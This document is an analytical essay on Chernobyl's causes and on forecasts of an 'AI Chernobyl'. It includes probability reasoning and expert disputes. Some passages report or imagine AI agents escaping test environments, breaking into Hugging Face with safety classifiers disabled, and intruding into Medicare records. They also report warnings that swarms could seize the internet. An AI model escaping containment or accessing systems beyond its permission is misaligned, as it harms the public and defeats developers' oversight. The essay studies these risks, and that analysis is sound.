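# Whether an AI Chernobyl is likely, and whether basic institutional competence would prevent it

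## What happened at Chernobyl and what an AI Chernobyl would be

An AI Chernobyl is a hypothetical accident in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system does severe harm to the public. The name comes from the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine, where a reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. Policy writers were making the comparison by 2023. *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (2023), from the Washington think tank CNAS, began with the reactor and attributed the disaster to a failure of simple safety measures. By 2026, AI researchers and company leaders were also making the comparison. Some of them mean the accident, and others mean the public revulsion that might follow it.

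People who invoke Chernobyl also usually assume that carelessness caused it. Between 1986 and 1992, the official investigators changed their view of who had been careless and how much of the disaster that carelessness explained.

### A reactor with two flaws

A nuclear reactor makes heat through a chain reaction. A uranium atom splits and releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The power holds steady when each split causes, on average, one more, and rises when it causes more than one. Reactivity measures how far the reaction is above or below this balance. Operators adjust it with control rods, which absorb neutrons. Lowering the rods into the core normally reduces reactivity, and raising them increases it.

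Unit 4 at Chernobyl was an RBMK-1000, a Soviet design that used graphite to slow the neutrons (slow ones split uranium more readily) and ordinary water to carry off the heat. Water also absorbs some neutrons, and steam absorbs far fewer because it is much less dense. So when more of the water boiled, more neutrons survived to split atoms, the power rose, and the extra heat boiled more water. Engineers call the steam bubbles voids, and a reactor that behaves this way has a positive void coefficient. The coefficient was slightly negative with fresh fuel, and in normal running other effects outweighed it. With older fuel and few control rods in the core, it could outweigh all the other effects. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), the later of two official explanations from the International Atomic Energy Agency, reports that the design documents gave the coefficient as negative.

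The control rods also had a design fault. A length of graphite hung below the absorbing part of each rod to keep water out of the space left when the rod was raised. When a rod was fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. Lowering the rod fully took 18 seconds. As it started down, the graphite pushed the water out of the bottom of the channel. Water absorbs neutrons and graphite hardly does, so this briefly raised the reactivity at the bottom of the core. An emergency shutdown, which engineers call a scram, could therefore begin by raising the power in part of the core if most of the rods were at the top. This is called the positive scram effect.

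The core also had little around it to contain an explosion. It sat under a 2,000-tonne cover plate, in a space that could withstand the steam from two fuel channels bursting at once. If more burst, the pressure would lift the plate and tear open the remaining channels.

### The test and the explosion

The accident happened during a safety test in April 1986. If a plant loses its electricity supply, its cooling pumps still need power. The RBMK's designers had proposed to take it from the turbine, which keeps spinning for a while under its own momentum. Engineers should have proved that this worked before Unit 4 went into service in December 1983, but they had not. A 1982 trial on the neighbouring Unit 3 had shown that the current did not last long enough, and further trials followed in 1984 and 1985 before the 1986 attempt.

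Staff began to reduce the power at 01:06 on 25 April and were at about half power before 04:00. At 14:00 they disconnected the emergency core cooling system, which floods the core if a pipe breaks. At the same time, the controller of the Kiev electricity grid asked them to postpone further reductions. The reactor ran at half power until 23:10, so the night shift had to carry out a test planned for the afternoon.

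The wait changed the core as well as the staff. Splitting uranium leads to xenon-135, a gas that strongly absorbs neutrons. After a cut in power, it builds up and slows the reaction. At 00:28 on 26 April, while the operators were switching from one control system to another, the power dropped from about 500 megawatts to 30. The test plan called for 700. To raise the power despite the xenon, they withdrew more and more control rods. By 01:03 they had the reactor steady at 200 megawatts, the most they could get, and they changed the plan on the spot and carried on.

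A rule required the operators to keep the equivalent of at least 15 rods in the core. Calculations after the accident put the figure at 8, out of 211 rods in all, a minute before the explosion. The IAEA's advisers thought the operator probably did not know this. The instruments that calculated the figure were about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes per reading, and the plant's computer was unreliable that night. The operators also misunderstood the rule as a way to keep the power even across a very large core. Nobody had taught them that removing rods made the void coefficient more dangerous.

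By 01:07 all eight main pumps were running, and the water was entering the core close to its boiling point. At 01:23:04 the staff shut off the steam to the turbine and the test began. Four of the pumps, which drew their power from that turbine, slowed down with it. Less water flowed through the core, and more of it boiled. At 01:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button and the control rods started down. Three seconds later alarms signalled that the power was rising too fast, and six seconds after that another signal indicated that a fuel channel had burst. The engineer's log for 01:24 records "severe shocks" and rods that had stopped partway.

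The physicist Edwin Lyman (2026) writes in *Why Is the US So Anxious to Unlearn the Lessons* that steam explosions at Chernobyl blew apart the core and the structures around it, and that fires burned for days.

The protections that the staff had switched off now appear to have mattered less to the accident than many retellings suggest. The chief engineer had authorised disconnecting the emergency cooling, and this made no difference to the explosion. The staff had also blocked a circuit that would have shut the reactor down when the turbines stopped, but their procedures required this at low power. Had the circuit worked, it would have dropped the same faulty rods into the core 36 seconds earlier, and the IAEA's advisers thought this might well have destroyed the reactor then. The advisers were troubled by the attitude at the plant. It ran for about eleven hours without emergency cooling,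 mostly because of a delay unrelated to the test, and this seems to have bothered no one.

### How many people died

The immediate death toll was about thirty. *Chernobyl at 40 years* (Gale, 2026), by a physician who treated the victims in Moscow, reports 29 deaths among more than 200 people with high radiation doses, and three more from the explosion. *Chernobyl Accident 1986*, by the World Nuclear Association, which represents the nuclear industry, gives the corresponding figures as 28 and two.

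The most quoted estimate of the long-term death toll comes from *Chernobyl* (2005), a World Health Organization news release on the findings of more than 100 scientists convened by the WHO and other agencies. The scientists concluded that up to 4,000 people could eventually die from the radiation. By mid-2005, fewer than 50 deaths had been directly attributed to it. According to the trade outlet NS Energy, about 3,940 of the 4,000 deaths were predictions. These covered emergency workers and residents of the most contaminated areas, but not the rest of Europe.

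Critics attacked the figure at once. openDemocracy's *Chernobyl's death toll* called the headline claim untrue. Laka, an anti-nuclear documentation centre in Amsterdam, says the agencies' own reports actually predict more than 9,000 deaths, and that many other studies predict several times as many. Lyman writes of tens of thousands of projected cancer cases across Europe, not all of them fatal. By contrast, the World Nuclear Association cites the United Nations' radiation committee, which found no evidence of a major effect on public health apart from about 5,000 thyroid cancers, 15 of them fatal.

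These numbers conflict less than they seem to, because some are counts of deaths that doctors have found and others are deaths that a model predicts from small doses across very large populations. The predicted deaths are nearly impossible to check. *Cancer incidence in northern Sweden* gives the usual reason, which is that a low dose adds so little to a person's ordinary risk of cancer that bigger causes hide the effect. *Cancers after Chornobyl* followed a group that began with 360,700 people from contaminated parts of Ukraine and found 450 thyroid cancers, compared with about 348 expected. It found no overall excess of solid tumours, but the group had 26,979 cancers of all kinds, and a few hundred extra cases could go unnoticed in a total of that size. The toll therefore ranges from about thirty people whose names are on record to several thousand, perhaps many more, whom nobody will ever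 identify.

Deaths are a poor measure of the accident's harm. The authorities moved hundreds of thousands of people from their homes. In *Chernobyl Is Still a Current Event, Forty Years Later*, the nuclear policy specialist Corey Hinderstein (2026) puts the cost of clean-up and compensation at nearly a trillion dollars.

### Two official explanations

In late August 1986, Soviet scientists led by Valeriy Legasov presented their account of the accident at a review meeting in Vienna. They acknowledged weaknesses in the reactor but blamed its operators, who had flagrantly broken the safety rules, according to a summary of the Soviet account in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. Within weeks, the IAEA's International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG) wrote up the account in its *Summary Report on the Post-accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), known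 as INSAG-1. The group found the Soviet explanation plausible and looked for no alternative, though it warned that some details would probably turn out to be wrong.

The delegation had not mentioned the fault in the rods. Analysts in other countries discovered it when they tried to reproduce the power surge on their computers and found that steam alone was hardly enough to cause it. They looked for another source of reactivity and identified the rods. Soviet experts conceded the point in 1987. Two Soviet inquiries, one of them a state commission under N. A. Shteynberg, then examined the design and the plant's records, and in 1992 the advisory group published its revised report, INSAG-7.

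Several of the alleged violations broke no rule. No rule forbade running the reactor for long below 700 megawatts. The group had written in 1986 that one did, relying on what Soviet experts told it in conversation. Nothing forbade running all eight pumps at once, either. Shteynberg's commission found no operator error behind the sudden loss of power at 00:28.

The revision also revealed earlier warnings. On 30 November 1975 the first RBMK, at Leningrad, had an accident that released radioactivity. Officials blamed a badly made fuel channel. A ministry commission that reviewed reactor safety the next year evidently did not believe this, since it called for work on the design, and the Kurchatov Institute, the reactor's scientific overseer, advised adding a faster shutdown system. Nobody built one or told staff at other plants what had really happened. In 1983 engineers at the Ignalina plant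 in Lithuania discovered the positive scram effect. The chief designer informed the other RBMK plants, said he would change the design, and announced limits on how far operators could raise the rods. Neither the design change nor the limits took effect. The prevailing opinion was that the dangerous combination of conditions would never arise, and the matter, in the group's words, "was forgotten". Hinderstein describes something closer to suppression, in which the authorities knew of the instability at low power and kept it from operators and the public.

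Within about six weeks of the explosion, the designers had announced modifications, including extra absorbers in the core, a doubling of the minimum number of control rods, and a stop that kept the rods from rising all the way out. These changes are the most telling evidence that, as Shteynberg's commission inferred, the designers had already understood the dangers and known the remedies.

In its revised report, the advisory group INSAG still held the operators partly responsible. They had raised nearly all the control rods, which would have crippled the emergency shutdown even if the rods had been sound. INSAG called it reprehensible that they changed the test while the reactor was in a state nobody had planned for. But it used the same word for the long failure to correct the known fault in the rods, and it now traced the accident to a deficient safety culture throughout the Soviet nuclear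 industry, from the design offices to the regulator. Safety culture, a term INSAG coined in its first report, means the habits and priorities that decide whether an organisation puts safety first when that takes time or money. Rules alone do not create a safety culture. The Soviet Union had nuclear safety regulations more than ten years before the explosion, and the regulator approved the RBMK although the design broke many of them.

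Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's deputy chief engineer, who directed the test and is usually the villain in retellings, disputed the revised account. In *Why INSAG has still got it wrong*, Dyatlov (1995) accused the group of repeating errors, including the claim that the high flow of water had brought the core close to boiling at its base. He had a strong motive to blame the designers, but if he was right on this point, another charge against the operators is wrong and the case against the design is no weaker. The group admitted that it could not say for certain what set off the surge, and asked whether this mattered, since any of several weaknesses could have done it.

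The comparison with AI depends a good deal on which of the two explanations people believe. On the 1986 account, the remedy is discipline in the control room, while on the 1992 account it is telling operators about known faults, paying outsiders to review the design, and giving the regulator some independence. The advisory group thought that a proper independent review would surely have exposed the faults and gone a long way towards averting the accident. An exchange on the forum LessWrong shows the difference between the two explanations. *Could you have stopped Chernobyl?* imagines a guard who enters the control room during a quarrel and has to decide whether to throw Dyatlov out. A commenter replied that the television series had invented the quarrel, and that if Dyatlov had died that morning, the accident would probably have happened some weeks or months later.

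The 1992 account is better supported by the evidence. The case against the operators relied largely on what the Soviet delegation, which had a stake in where the blame fell, said in Vienna, and some of the alleged violations were not against the operating rules.

### A definition in four parts

The forum post also argues that AI developers are still designing the reactor, not yet living through the night of the accident. Another commenter objected that AI has no control room, only a field of research whose progress many people consider vital. Both remarks are fair, and they show how loosely the analogy can be applied. A forecast about an AI Chernobyl needs a definition that people can use to judge whether an actual event qualifies.

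An AI Chernobyl is an accident in which an AI system causes severe harm outside the premises of its developer, the organisation that trained it. The developer does not intend the harm, the public can trace it to AI, and society as a whole survives and recovers.

"Severe" has no natural threshold, but a reasonable one is dozens of deaths, the loss for several days of something that millions of people depend on, or damage on a comparable scale. A death count alone would not be enough, because a count of thirty conveys little of the harm done in 1986. The condition about premises excludes an accident that wrecks only a company's own servers, however expensive.

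Public attribution is the easiest condition to take for granted. The Soviet authorities tried to conceal the explosion, and Gale recalls that the world found out when the fallout reached radiation sensors at a nuclear plant in Sweden. The people nearest to the explosion still lacked adequate information for about two years, according to the Chernobyl Forum, the group of agencies behind the 2005 estimate. An AI system leaves nothing like fallout for sensors in another country to detect. The evidence would be mostly computer logs, often held by the developer.

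### Hard cases

Suppose a developer is testing an agent, an AI system that pursues a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line. The agent gets out of its test environment, breaks into the computers that settle payments between a country's banks, and corrupts the records. For a week, cards do not work and wages do not arrive. Nobody wanted this, investigators trace the failure to the agent, and the banks eventually restore their data. This is an AI Chernobyl even if nobody dies. It would still be one if a bank had bought the agent and was running it on the bank's own machines, because the harm would fall outside the developer's premises. An outage of twenty minutes would be only an incident, meaning an event in which an AI system does something that its operator did not authorise and that harms others or could have done so.

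Now suppose that a criminal causes the same week-long outage with a model that anyone can use. A definition based only on the developer's intentions would include this case, because the developer did not intend the outage either. The word "accident" excludes it, because the criminal used AI to make the banks fail on purpose, which is misuse. Journalists may not observe this distinction. Landymore (2026), in *Top AI Researchers Terrified of a "Chernobyl Moment"*, goes straight from the Chernobyl comparison to hackers with AI tools. The distinction matters for two reasons. First, someone who counts crimes as well as accidents will arrive at a higher probability, so two forecasters can disagree without noticing that they are predicting different things. Second, the remedies differ. A developer guards against the escaped agent by containing and watching its own tests, and against the criminal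 by controlling who may use the model and for what.

Some events involve both misuse and an accident. A thief might tell an AI agent to rob one bank, and the agent might bring down the whole country's payment system in the process. The theft is misuse, but the collapse is an accident because neither the thief nor the developer wanted it. Classifying each harm by whether somebody intended it settles most such cases, though a court would have a hard time with a thief who did not care about the wider damage.

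A slow harm that nobody notices would not be an AI Chernobyl, because the harm has to be attributed to AI. If a model that advises doctors leaned slightly towards the wrong drug, it might kill several hundred people a year in a large country. After ten years it would have killed more people than Chernobyl's radiation has been shown to have killed since 1986, but no one would know. The nearest parallel is the low-dose cancers, which became a subject of public debate only because the reactor fire had already drawn attention to them. If a statistician later traced the deaths to the model, the case would then meet the definition, which does not require an accident to be sudden. The first candidate The Spectator considers for an AI Chernobyl is a stock market crash. It could be unclear for years whether AI had caused the crash, because AI systems, simpler programs and frightened people would all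 have been selling at the same time.

A near miss is an incident that could have caused severe harm but did not, so it falls outside the definition. In 1979, for example, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania suffered a severe accident, but the containment building kept most of the radioactivity in. Near misses are still the best evidence about accidents that have not happened yet. Anyone who had followed up the earlier incidents at Leningrad and Ignalina would have had such evidence about Chernobyl.

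Human extinction would be worse than an AI Chernobyl, but it would not count as one because people could not recover from it. The distinction matters because many of the questions people ask about an AI Chernobyl concern what governments and companies would do afterwards. Estimates of the two risks are also easy to confuse. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collects estimates of "p(doom)", the probability that AI ends in catastrophe for humanity. They run from 99.99% (the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy) through 10–25% (Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic) to the view of the AI scientist Yann LeCun that it is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, offers 10–20% and calls all such figures wild guesses. None of these estimates is for a recoverable accident, such as a week without banking services, which someone could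 think quite probable even if they thought extinction nearly impossible.

### The accident and the "Chernobyl moment"

In June 2026 Stephen Casper, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, spoke at a conference in Beijing and told WIRED that "AI doesn't need a Chernobyl moment". Landymore, who reported the remark, noted that Casper had not explained it, and interpreted it as a fear of both the catastrophe and the damage it would do to AI's reputation. A few months earlier, Futurism's *Blast Radius* had cited a report in The Economist that industry leaders were worried about such an event. *Blast Radius* also quoted the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, who prefers a comparison with the 1937 fire that destroyed the airship Hindenburg and ended the world's interest in airships.

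Wooldridge's example, the Hindenburg fire, shows that an accident can damage a technology's standing even if it kills far fewer people than many forgotten shipwrecks did. A *Chernobyl moment* in this sense is a political change in which the public and governments lose confidence in a technology and act accordingly. It needs a separate name from an AI Chernobyl, the accident itself, because either can happen without the other. An AI system could cause a terrible accident that the public blamed on a careless bank and forgot within a year. A crime committed with AI, or a well-publicised near miss, could turn opinion against the technology without an AI Chernobyl.

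People also disagree on whether the turn would be a good thing. Investors in AI have an obvious reason to fear it, while someone who thinks the industry is reckless might believe nothing else could force rules on it. One commenter on the LessWrong post suggested that the retreat from nuclear power after Chernobyl may have been a worse disaster than the accident itself. Someone replied that very little is lost by going slowly. From here on, "AI Chernobyl" means only the accident.

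### Four claims

People who say that AI is heading for its Chernobyl usually assert several things at once:

1. **An AI Chernobyl is likely.** This says little until the speaker names a period, since over a long enough time almost any accident becomes likely.
2. **It will come before safety standards mature.** A safety standard is a written, checkable requirement that an industry or a law applies to every developer. The claim concerns the order of events: if there is an accident, it will find the standards missing or half-built.
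3. **Basic institutional competence would prevent it.** The term covers the consistent use of safety practices that are already known, affordable and routine in other hazardous industries. To test the claim on a particular accident, one asks whether some measure that people knew of and could afford beforehand, with no new science, would have stopped it. Some safety researchers hold the opposite, that certain accidents happen to well-run organisations too.
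4. **Careless developers would carry on after it.** A careless developer is one that omits safety practices which its competitors regard as basic.

Any one of these four claims can be true while the other three are false. If only the first holds, an accident is likely, but good standards arrive within a few years and the accident comes a decade later, in a well-run company whose systems have become too complicated for anyone to foresee how they fail. Careless developers then go out of business because of the shock. If only the claim about timing holds, the overall danger is small but falls almost entirely in the years before the standards, no known practice would catch the cause, and one accident is enough to make everyone careful. The claim about competence could be the only true one if nearly every developer already followed the known practices. An accident would then be improbable, the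 remaining risk would lie with firms that broke mature standards, and those firms would not survive the scandal. Finally, careless developers might carry on after any accident, much as RBMK reactors kept running after 1986, even if the accident was never likely, would have come late, and could not have been prevented by the best management.

For a forecaster, the claims are more closely connected than this. The accident becomes less likely if ordinary competence would prevent it and developers acquire that competence, and a second accident becomes more likely if careless developers ignore the first. But an accident can be preventable and still be likely, which people often overlook. The explosion at Chernobyl passes the test for preventability about as clearly as any accident could, because the remedies had been on paper for three years, and some of them for ten.

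## How likely such an accident is

In the autumn of 2026, several prominent people in AI warned of a disaster within about a year. They had different events in mind, and some claimed much more than others, but journalists tended to report the warnings together, as if they were one forecast.

### Who expects what, and by when

The most direct prediction came from Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, the kind of program behind today's AI. Landymore (2026), in *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"*, quotes him as telling the Guardian in early November 2026 that "either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl", which means within about fourteen months. According to 444's *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót* (2026), a Hungarian report on the interview, he meant a worldwide power cut caused by an AI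 attack, or a hack that stops the global payment system for a week. He thinks the world would recover. He also compared the break-ins by AI agents that came to light that summer to the accident at Three Mile Island.

The event Hinton describes is broader than an AI Chernobyl. It would affect the whole world, whereas a week without payments in one country would be enough to qualify as an AI Chernobyl. It also includes sabotage directed by people, which is misuse rather than an accident. Landymore writes that the AI systems might act on their own or at the direction of "nefarious actors".

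A month earlier, the news site Axios had reported that many industry insiders expected a major event within six to twelve months, or by October 2027 at the latest. PJ Media's *AI Executives Believe a Serious 'Incident" Is 'Inevitable'* (2026) reproduces Axios's wording, which describes a large-scale event, most likely a cyberattack, that cuts off financial services, internet connections, "or even power and water". Many leading researchers and executives think an incident on this scale is inevitable, according to a Czech summary of the same report, iDNES.cz's *Lídři v oblasti AI čekají katastrofickou událost*. NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident* lists the two scenarios that companies have been discussing. One is an accident in which a swarm of agents escapes from a developer's internal tests, and the other is deliberate misuse, in which a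 criminal finds a new way to exploit a model that is already available. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company's exercises cover a range of scenarios, which "are not treated as inevitable".

The insiders' prediction will be hard to judge, even afterwards. They are anonymous, and "many" could mean eight people out of ten or eight out of two hundred. A "major event" also has no minimum length or cost, so people could disagree about whether to count an agent causing one bank's systems to fail for an afternoon in March 2027.

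Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, started the autumn's argument in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He began with the break-in by a swarm of OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. He granted that it hurt no one and cost little, but he worried that in six to twelve months a swarm "could be capable" of taking over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one controller, and that the damage might reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

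Amodei's claim is about what a swarm could do, and he attached no probability to it. For the damage to happen, a swarm with that ability has to exist, it has to behave as badly as the one in July and get loose, and defenders have to fail to stop it in time. Someone who gave each of these three steps an even chance would put the chance of disaster at one in eight. Many retellings dropped the conditions. Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens*, for example, reports simply that Amodei warned a swarm could take over the internet.

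People who work in computer security quickly objected, as Sabin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*. Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security firm Expel, called the idea of a malicious swarm "far-fetched" and complained that anyone can invent such plots if they don't have to explain how they would actually happen. Numa Dhamani of iVerify thought taking over the whole internet would be nearly impossible, and expensive, because it runs on so many different networks and technologies. She also asked what "take over" would mean in practice.

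Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, said that a swarm of AI agents is constrained in a way that botnets never were, because it needs a model and a great deal of computing power. An ordinary botnet runs on other people's machines and costs its owner little to keep going. If attackers run a swarm on a commercial model, the model's owner can watch them and cut them off, and if they use an open-weight model, which anyone can download, they have to pay for the computing themselves.

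Lee's argument is good against criminals but weaker against an escape from a developer's own tests, because those agents are already running on the developer's computers at the developer's expense. The developer can switch them off only after noticing them. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, OpenAI detected the unusual activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had announced the intrusion.

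Other professionals Sabin asked agreed with Amodei, at least in part. Rahul Madduluri of the security firm Doppel said that persistent swarms could already do many billions of dollars of damage, since they would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a global effect. Jack Nelson, head of information security at the software company Ivanti, said a swarm could be dangerous without being perfect. Sabin also mentions a worm, a program that spreads by itself, which researchers at Calif built with help from AI models. It could take over accounts on the Chinese messaging service WeChat and spread to each victim's contacts without anyone clicking on anything.

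The two camps disagree less than they appear to in the headlines. Dhamani and Lee doubt that a swarm could seize and hold the whole internet, but an AI Chernobyl would require far less. Nothing they said rules out one country's payments failing for a week, for example. Notch's objection is broader, because he doubts the idea of a malicious swarm at all, but researchers at Google and Anthropic had described hackers using swarms only the week before. He does have a point that Amodei left out steps. As Sabin notes, the agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a hacking test with their safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous behaviour, switched off. Amodei did not explain how the same thing would happen in a system with its filters on.

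The three warnings in three months are also not independent evidence. Amodei argued from the Hugging Face break-in, Hinton pointed to the same summer, and the insiders work in the industry where the break-in happened. The expectation is older than that summer. The Economist's report of worried AI chiefs, relayed in Tangermann's *AI CEOs Worried About Chernobyl-Style Event*, had appeared by March 2026. The summer's incidents may have affected when people expect an accident more than whether they expect one.

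### What the speakers stand to gain

Critics suspect that the warnings are advertising, because saying a program could bring down the internet implies that it is very capable. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* argues that AI executives talk about future catastrophe to distract from the harm their products do now. It adds that even the nuclear industry never tried this and always played down its risks. The companies had money at stake in 2026. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Anthropic had confidentially filed draft papers for a possible share sale and that Elon Musk's xAI had raised $20 billion. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* describes opinions of Amodei's essay ranging from a marketing ploy before the share sale to a proposal that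 did not go nearly far enough.

The suspicion fits talk of extinction better than it fits these forecasts. Nobody can check soon whether AI will end humanity, so an executive risks little by saying that it might. A forecast of a disaster by October 2027 can be publicly proved wrong within a year. It also invites regulation, and a company that hopes to sell shares has good reason not to tell investors that its industry is about to cause a disaster. This may be why the insiders spoke to Axios anonymously while OpenAI's official statement was much milder. AI companies have a commercial interest in making the technology sound powerful, but also in not admitting that an accident is close.

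Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) observes that insiders at the big developers work with new models weeks before the public sees them, and have early data on future models months in advance. That is a reason to believe them about what agents will soon be able to do, but much less of a reason to believe them about how quickly a bank can restore its records from a backup or how long an electricity grid would stay down. The engineers who run banks and grids know more about recovery, and the forecast depends on that as much as on what agents can do.

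The same limit applies to Hinton, whose expertise is in neural networks. He has less to gain than the executives. He left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers, according to the Greek site iefimerida's *«Ίσως τελικά η ανθρωπότητα να ήταν καλύτερα χωρίς την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη»*, and says he has a duty to stake his reputation on doing so. But the interview accompanied a new documentary in which he appears, and striking statements help publicize a film.

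Security firms sell protection, so they benefit from fear. Madduluri's and Nelson's warnings serve that interest. Notch's and Dhamani's doubts are a little more credible because they go against it. But a firm that built its products to stop familiar attacks may prefer to believe that attacks will stay familiar.

### What the nuclear record can prove

A forecaster who distrusts estimates from people with a stake in the answer can use a count of past accidents instead. Nuclear power has been running long enough to show how useful such counts are.

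The World Nuclear Association's *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors* lists three significant accidents in more than 18,500 reactor-years, where a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year. They are Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, where a tsunami knocked out the cooling in 2011. That is about 0.00016 accidents per reactor-year. At that rate, the world's roughly 440 reactors would have about one accident every 14 years.

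Three accidents are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The usual 95% range for the expected number, given a count of three, is about 0.6 to 8.8, so the evidence is consistent with anything from one accident every 68 years to one every five.

The count also depends on which accidents are included. The Association calls only Chernobyl and Fukushima "major", and Three Mile Island was a near miss. With two accidents, the interval is 21 years. But three reactor cores melted at Fukushima, so counting wrecked reactors gives five, or about one every eight years. The list of three accidents also omits the 1975 accident at Leningrad and the 1989 partial meltdown at Greifswald in East Germany. The Association represents the industry, so it has an obvious reason to prefer a short list.

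Engineers can also calculate a rate from the design. They estimate how often each pump, valve and power supply fails, then work out how often combined failures would damage the core. The Association reports that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires each reactor's calculated rate to be no more than one such event in 10,000 years. American utilities ask for one in 100,000 years, and the best plants now running reach about one in a million.

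The first two of these figures can be checked against the record. If every reactor had just met the Commission's limit, the world should have seen about 1.9 such accidents in 18,500 reactor-years, and the chance of three or more would be about 28%, so the record is consistent with that limit. If every reactor had met the utilities' figure, the world should have seen about 0.19, and the chance of three or more would be about one in a thousand. The world's reactors as a whole have therefore not been that safe. The calculations for modern plants could still be right, since the record includes old designs and a Soviet one that American rules never covered.

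Experience cannot test the figure of one in a million, because the world's 440 reactors would have to run for about 2,300 years before anyone could expect a single accident. Confidence in such a figure comes from engineering analysis, which is only as good as its list of things that can go wrong. An AI agent has no parts with known failure rates, like a reactor's pumps and valves, so a forecaster of AI accidents cannot do this analysis and has to rely on counting past accidents.

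### Four years without one

No publicly known event between the end of 2022, when ChatGPT brought AI models to the general public, and November 2026 clearly qualifies as an AI Chernobyl. A short calculation shows how reassuring those four years should be.

Suppose that accidents strike at random, at an average rate that never changes. Divide a year into a large number of short intervals, n of them. The chance of an accident in any one interval is the rate divided by n, so the chance that the whole year passes quietly is (1 − rate/n) multiplied by itself n times. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches exp(−rate), where exp is the exponential function. The chance of at least one accident in a given time is therefore

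P = 1 − exp(−rate × time).

A 50% chance of such an accident within a year corresponds to a rate of 0.69 a year. At that rate, the chance of four years in a row without an accident is one in sixteen, or about 6%. Statisticians conventionally reject a rate if it would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. Four years without an accident are therefore enough to reject only rates above about 0.75 a year, or a 53% chance within twelve months.

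| Chance of an accident within a year | Rate per year | Chance that four years pass without one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 66% |
| 25% | 0.29 | 32% |
| 50% | 0.69 | 6% |
| 80% | 1.61 | 0.2% |
| 90% | 2.30 | 0.01% |

An insider's forecast of a 50% chance of the accident within a year thus narrowly passes the test. A 90% forecast fails if the danger has been constant since 2022, so anyone that confident also has to claim that the danger has grown.

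Amodei writes that the models of 2023 could not act as agents in any coherent way and were not capable of significant cyberattacks. On this view, the absence of an accident in 2023 tells us nothing about the risk from more capable models. If the relevant period began only a year ago, one year without an accident rules out only rates above three a year, at which the chance of at least one accident in twelve months is 95%. Almost every forecast is below that rate and so is consistent with the record.

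The starting date matters just as much for a single best estimate. For events that have never happened, a rule that goes back to Pierre-Simon Laplace puts the chance that the next m months will pass without an accident, after n months without one, at (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). With 48 accident-free months behind and 12 ahead, this is 49/61, which leaves a 20% chance of an accident within the year. With only 12 accident-free months behind, it is 13/25, and the chance of an accident is 48%. The rule is crude because it begins by treating every possible monthly chance, from zero to certainty, as equally plausible, which is much too pessimistic for most kinds of disaster. But the whole difference between 20% and 48% comes from the choice of starting date, which can't be settled by counting accidents.

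The rate of such accidents is not fixed. Amodei (2026) recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that in the years before Anthropic was founded he thought it wrong to treat AI as having a fixed probability of disaster, because the risk depends on what developers and governments choose to do. The formula is still useful for working out what a record without such an accident rules out, which is rather little.

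Several public databases collect smaller AI incidents, which are more common than disasters. A rise in recorded incidents does not necessarily mean that a disaster is getting closer, because a database can hold only the events that somebody noticed, traced to AI and made public. In one 2026 incident, OpenAI's models broke into records of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to *Top Executives Meet to Prepare for 'Catastrophic AI Event' Viewed as 'Inevitible'*, an article on the partisan American site The Western Journal, OpenAI's chief strategy officer Jason Kwon indicated in public testimony that Australian officials would probably never have known if the company had not told them. Countries will therefore seem more dangerous if their developers disclose more incidents.

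Errors in the other direction, where events are wrongly blamed on rogue AI, are common too. In the autumn of 2026 a hacker used AI tools to steal data on tens of thousands of customers of South Korean banks, according to the security firm CrowdStrike. Digital Trends described this misuse as the work of rogue AI agents. In November, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US Federal Aviation Administration suffered failures. The Secretary of Homeland Security, Markwayne Mullin, said on television that a contact in the technology business suspected a superintelligence, though he himself was 98% certain that the failures were not cyberattacks. IBTimes UK attributes them to a router installation at the aviation agency, a software bug at the bank and a shortage of network capacity at Microsoft. A database that relied on the first week's headlines would have gained several false entries.

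Even a perfect list of AI accidents would not give an accident rate. Nuclear engineers divide accidents by reactor-years. Doing the same for AI would require knowing how many agents were running, for how long, and what they had access to. If a database has twice as many entries this year as last, the agents may have become more dangerous, or there may be twice as many agents, or twice as many reporters covering them.

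### Why the past rate may mislead

The coming year could be much riskier than the years before it because of the number of agents and what people let them access. Suppose, for illustration, that the danger doubles every year. If the first of the four quiet years carried one unit of risk, the next three carried two, four and eight, for a total of fifteen. The year ahead would carry sixteen. Under this assumption, the four quiet years exclude only forecasts above 96% for the next twelve months. Someone who predicts a 50% chance would not be surprised by the quiet, since their forecast implies a 52% chance that the past four years would pass without an accident. The record is therefore almost no evidence against the insiders' forecasts, though it nearly ruled them out under a constant rate.

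That makes the forecast possible, but not necessarily probable. Nobody has shown that the danger doubles every year. The event the insiders describe also includes deliberate attacks, so the chance of an accident alone must be lower than whatever figure they have in mind.

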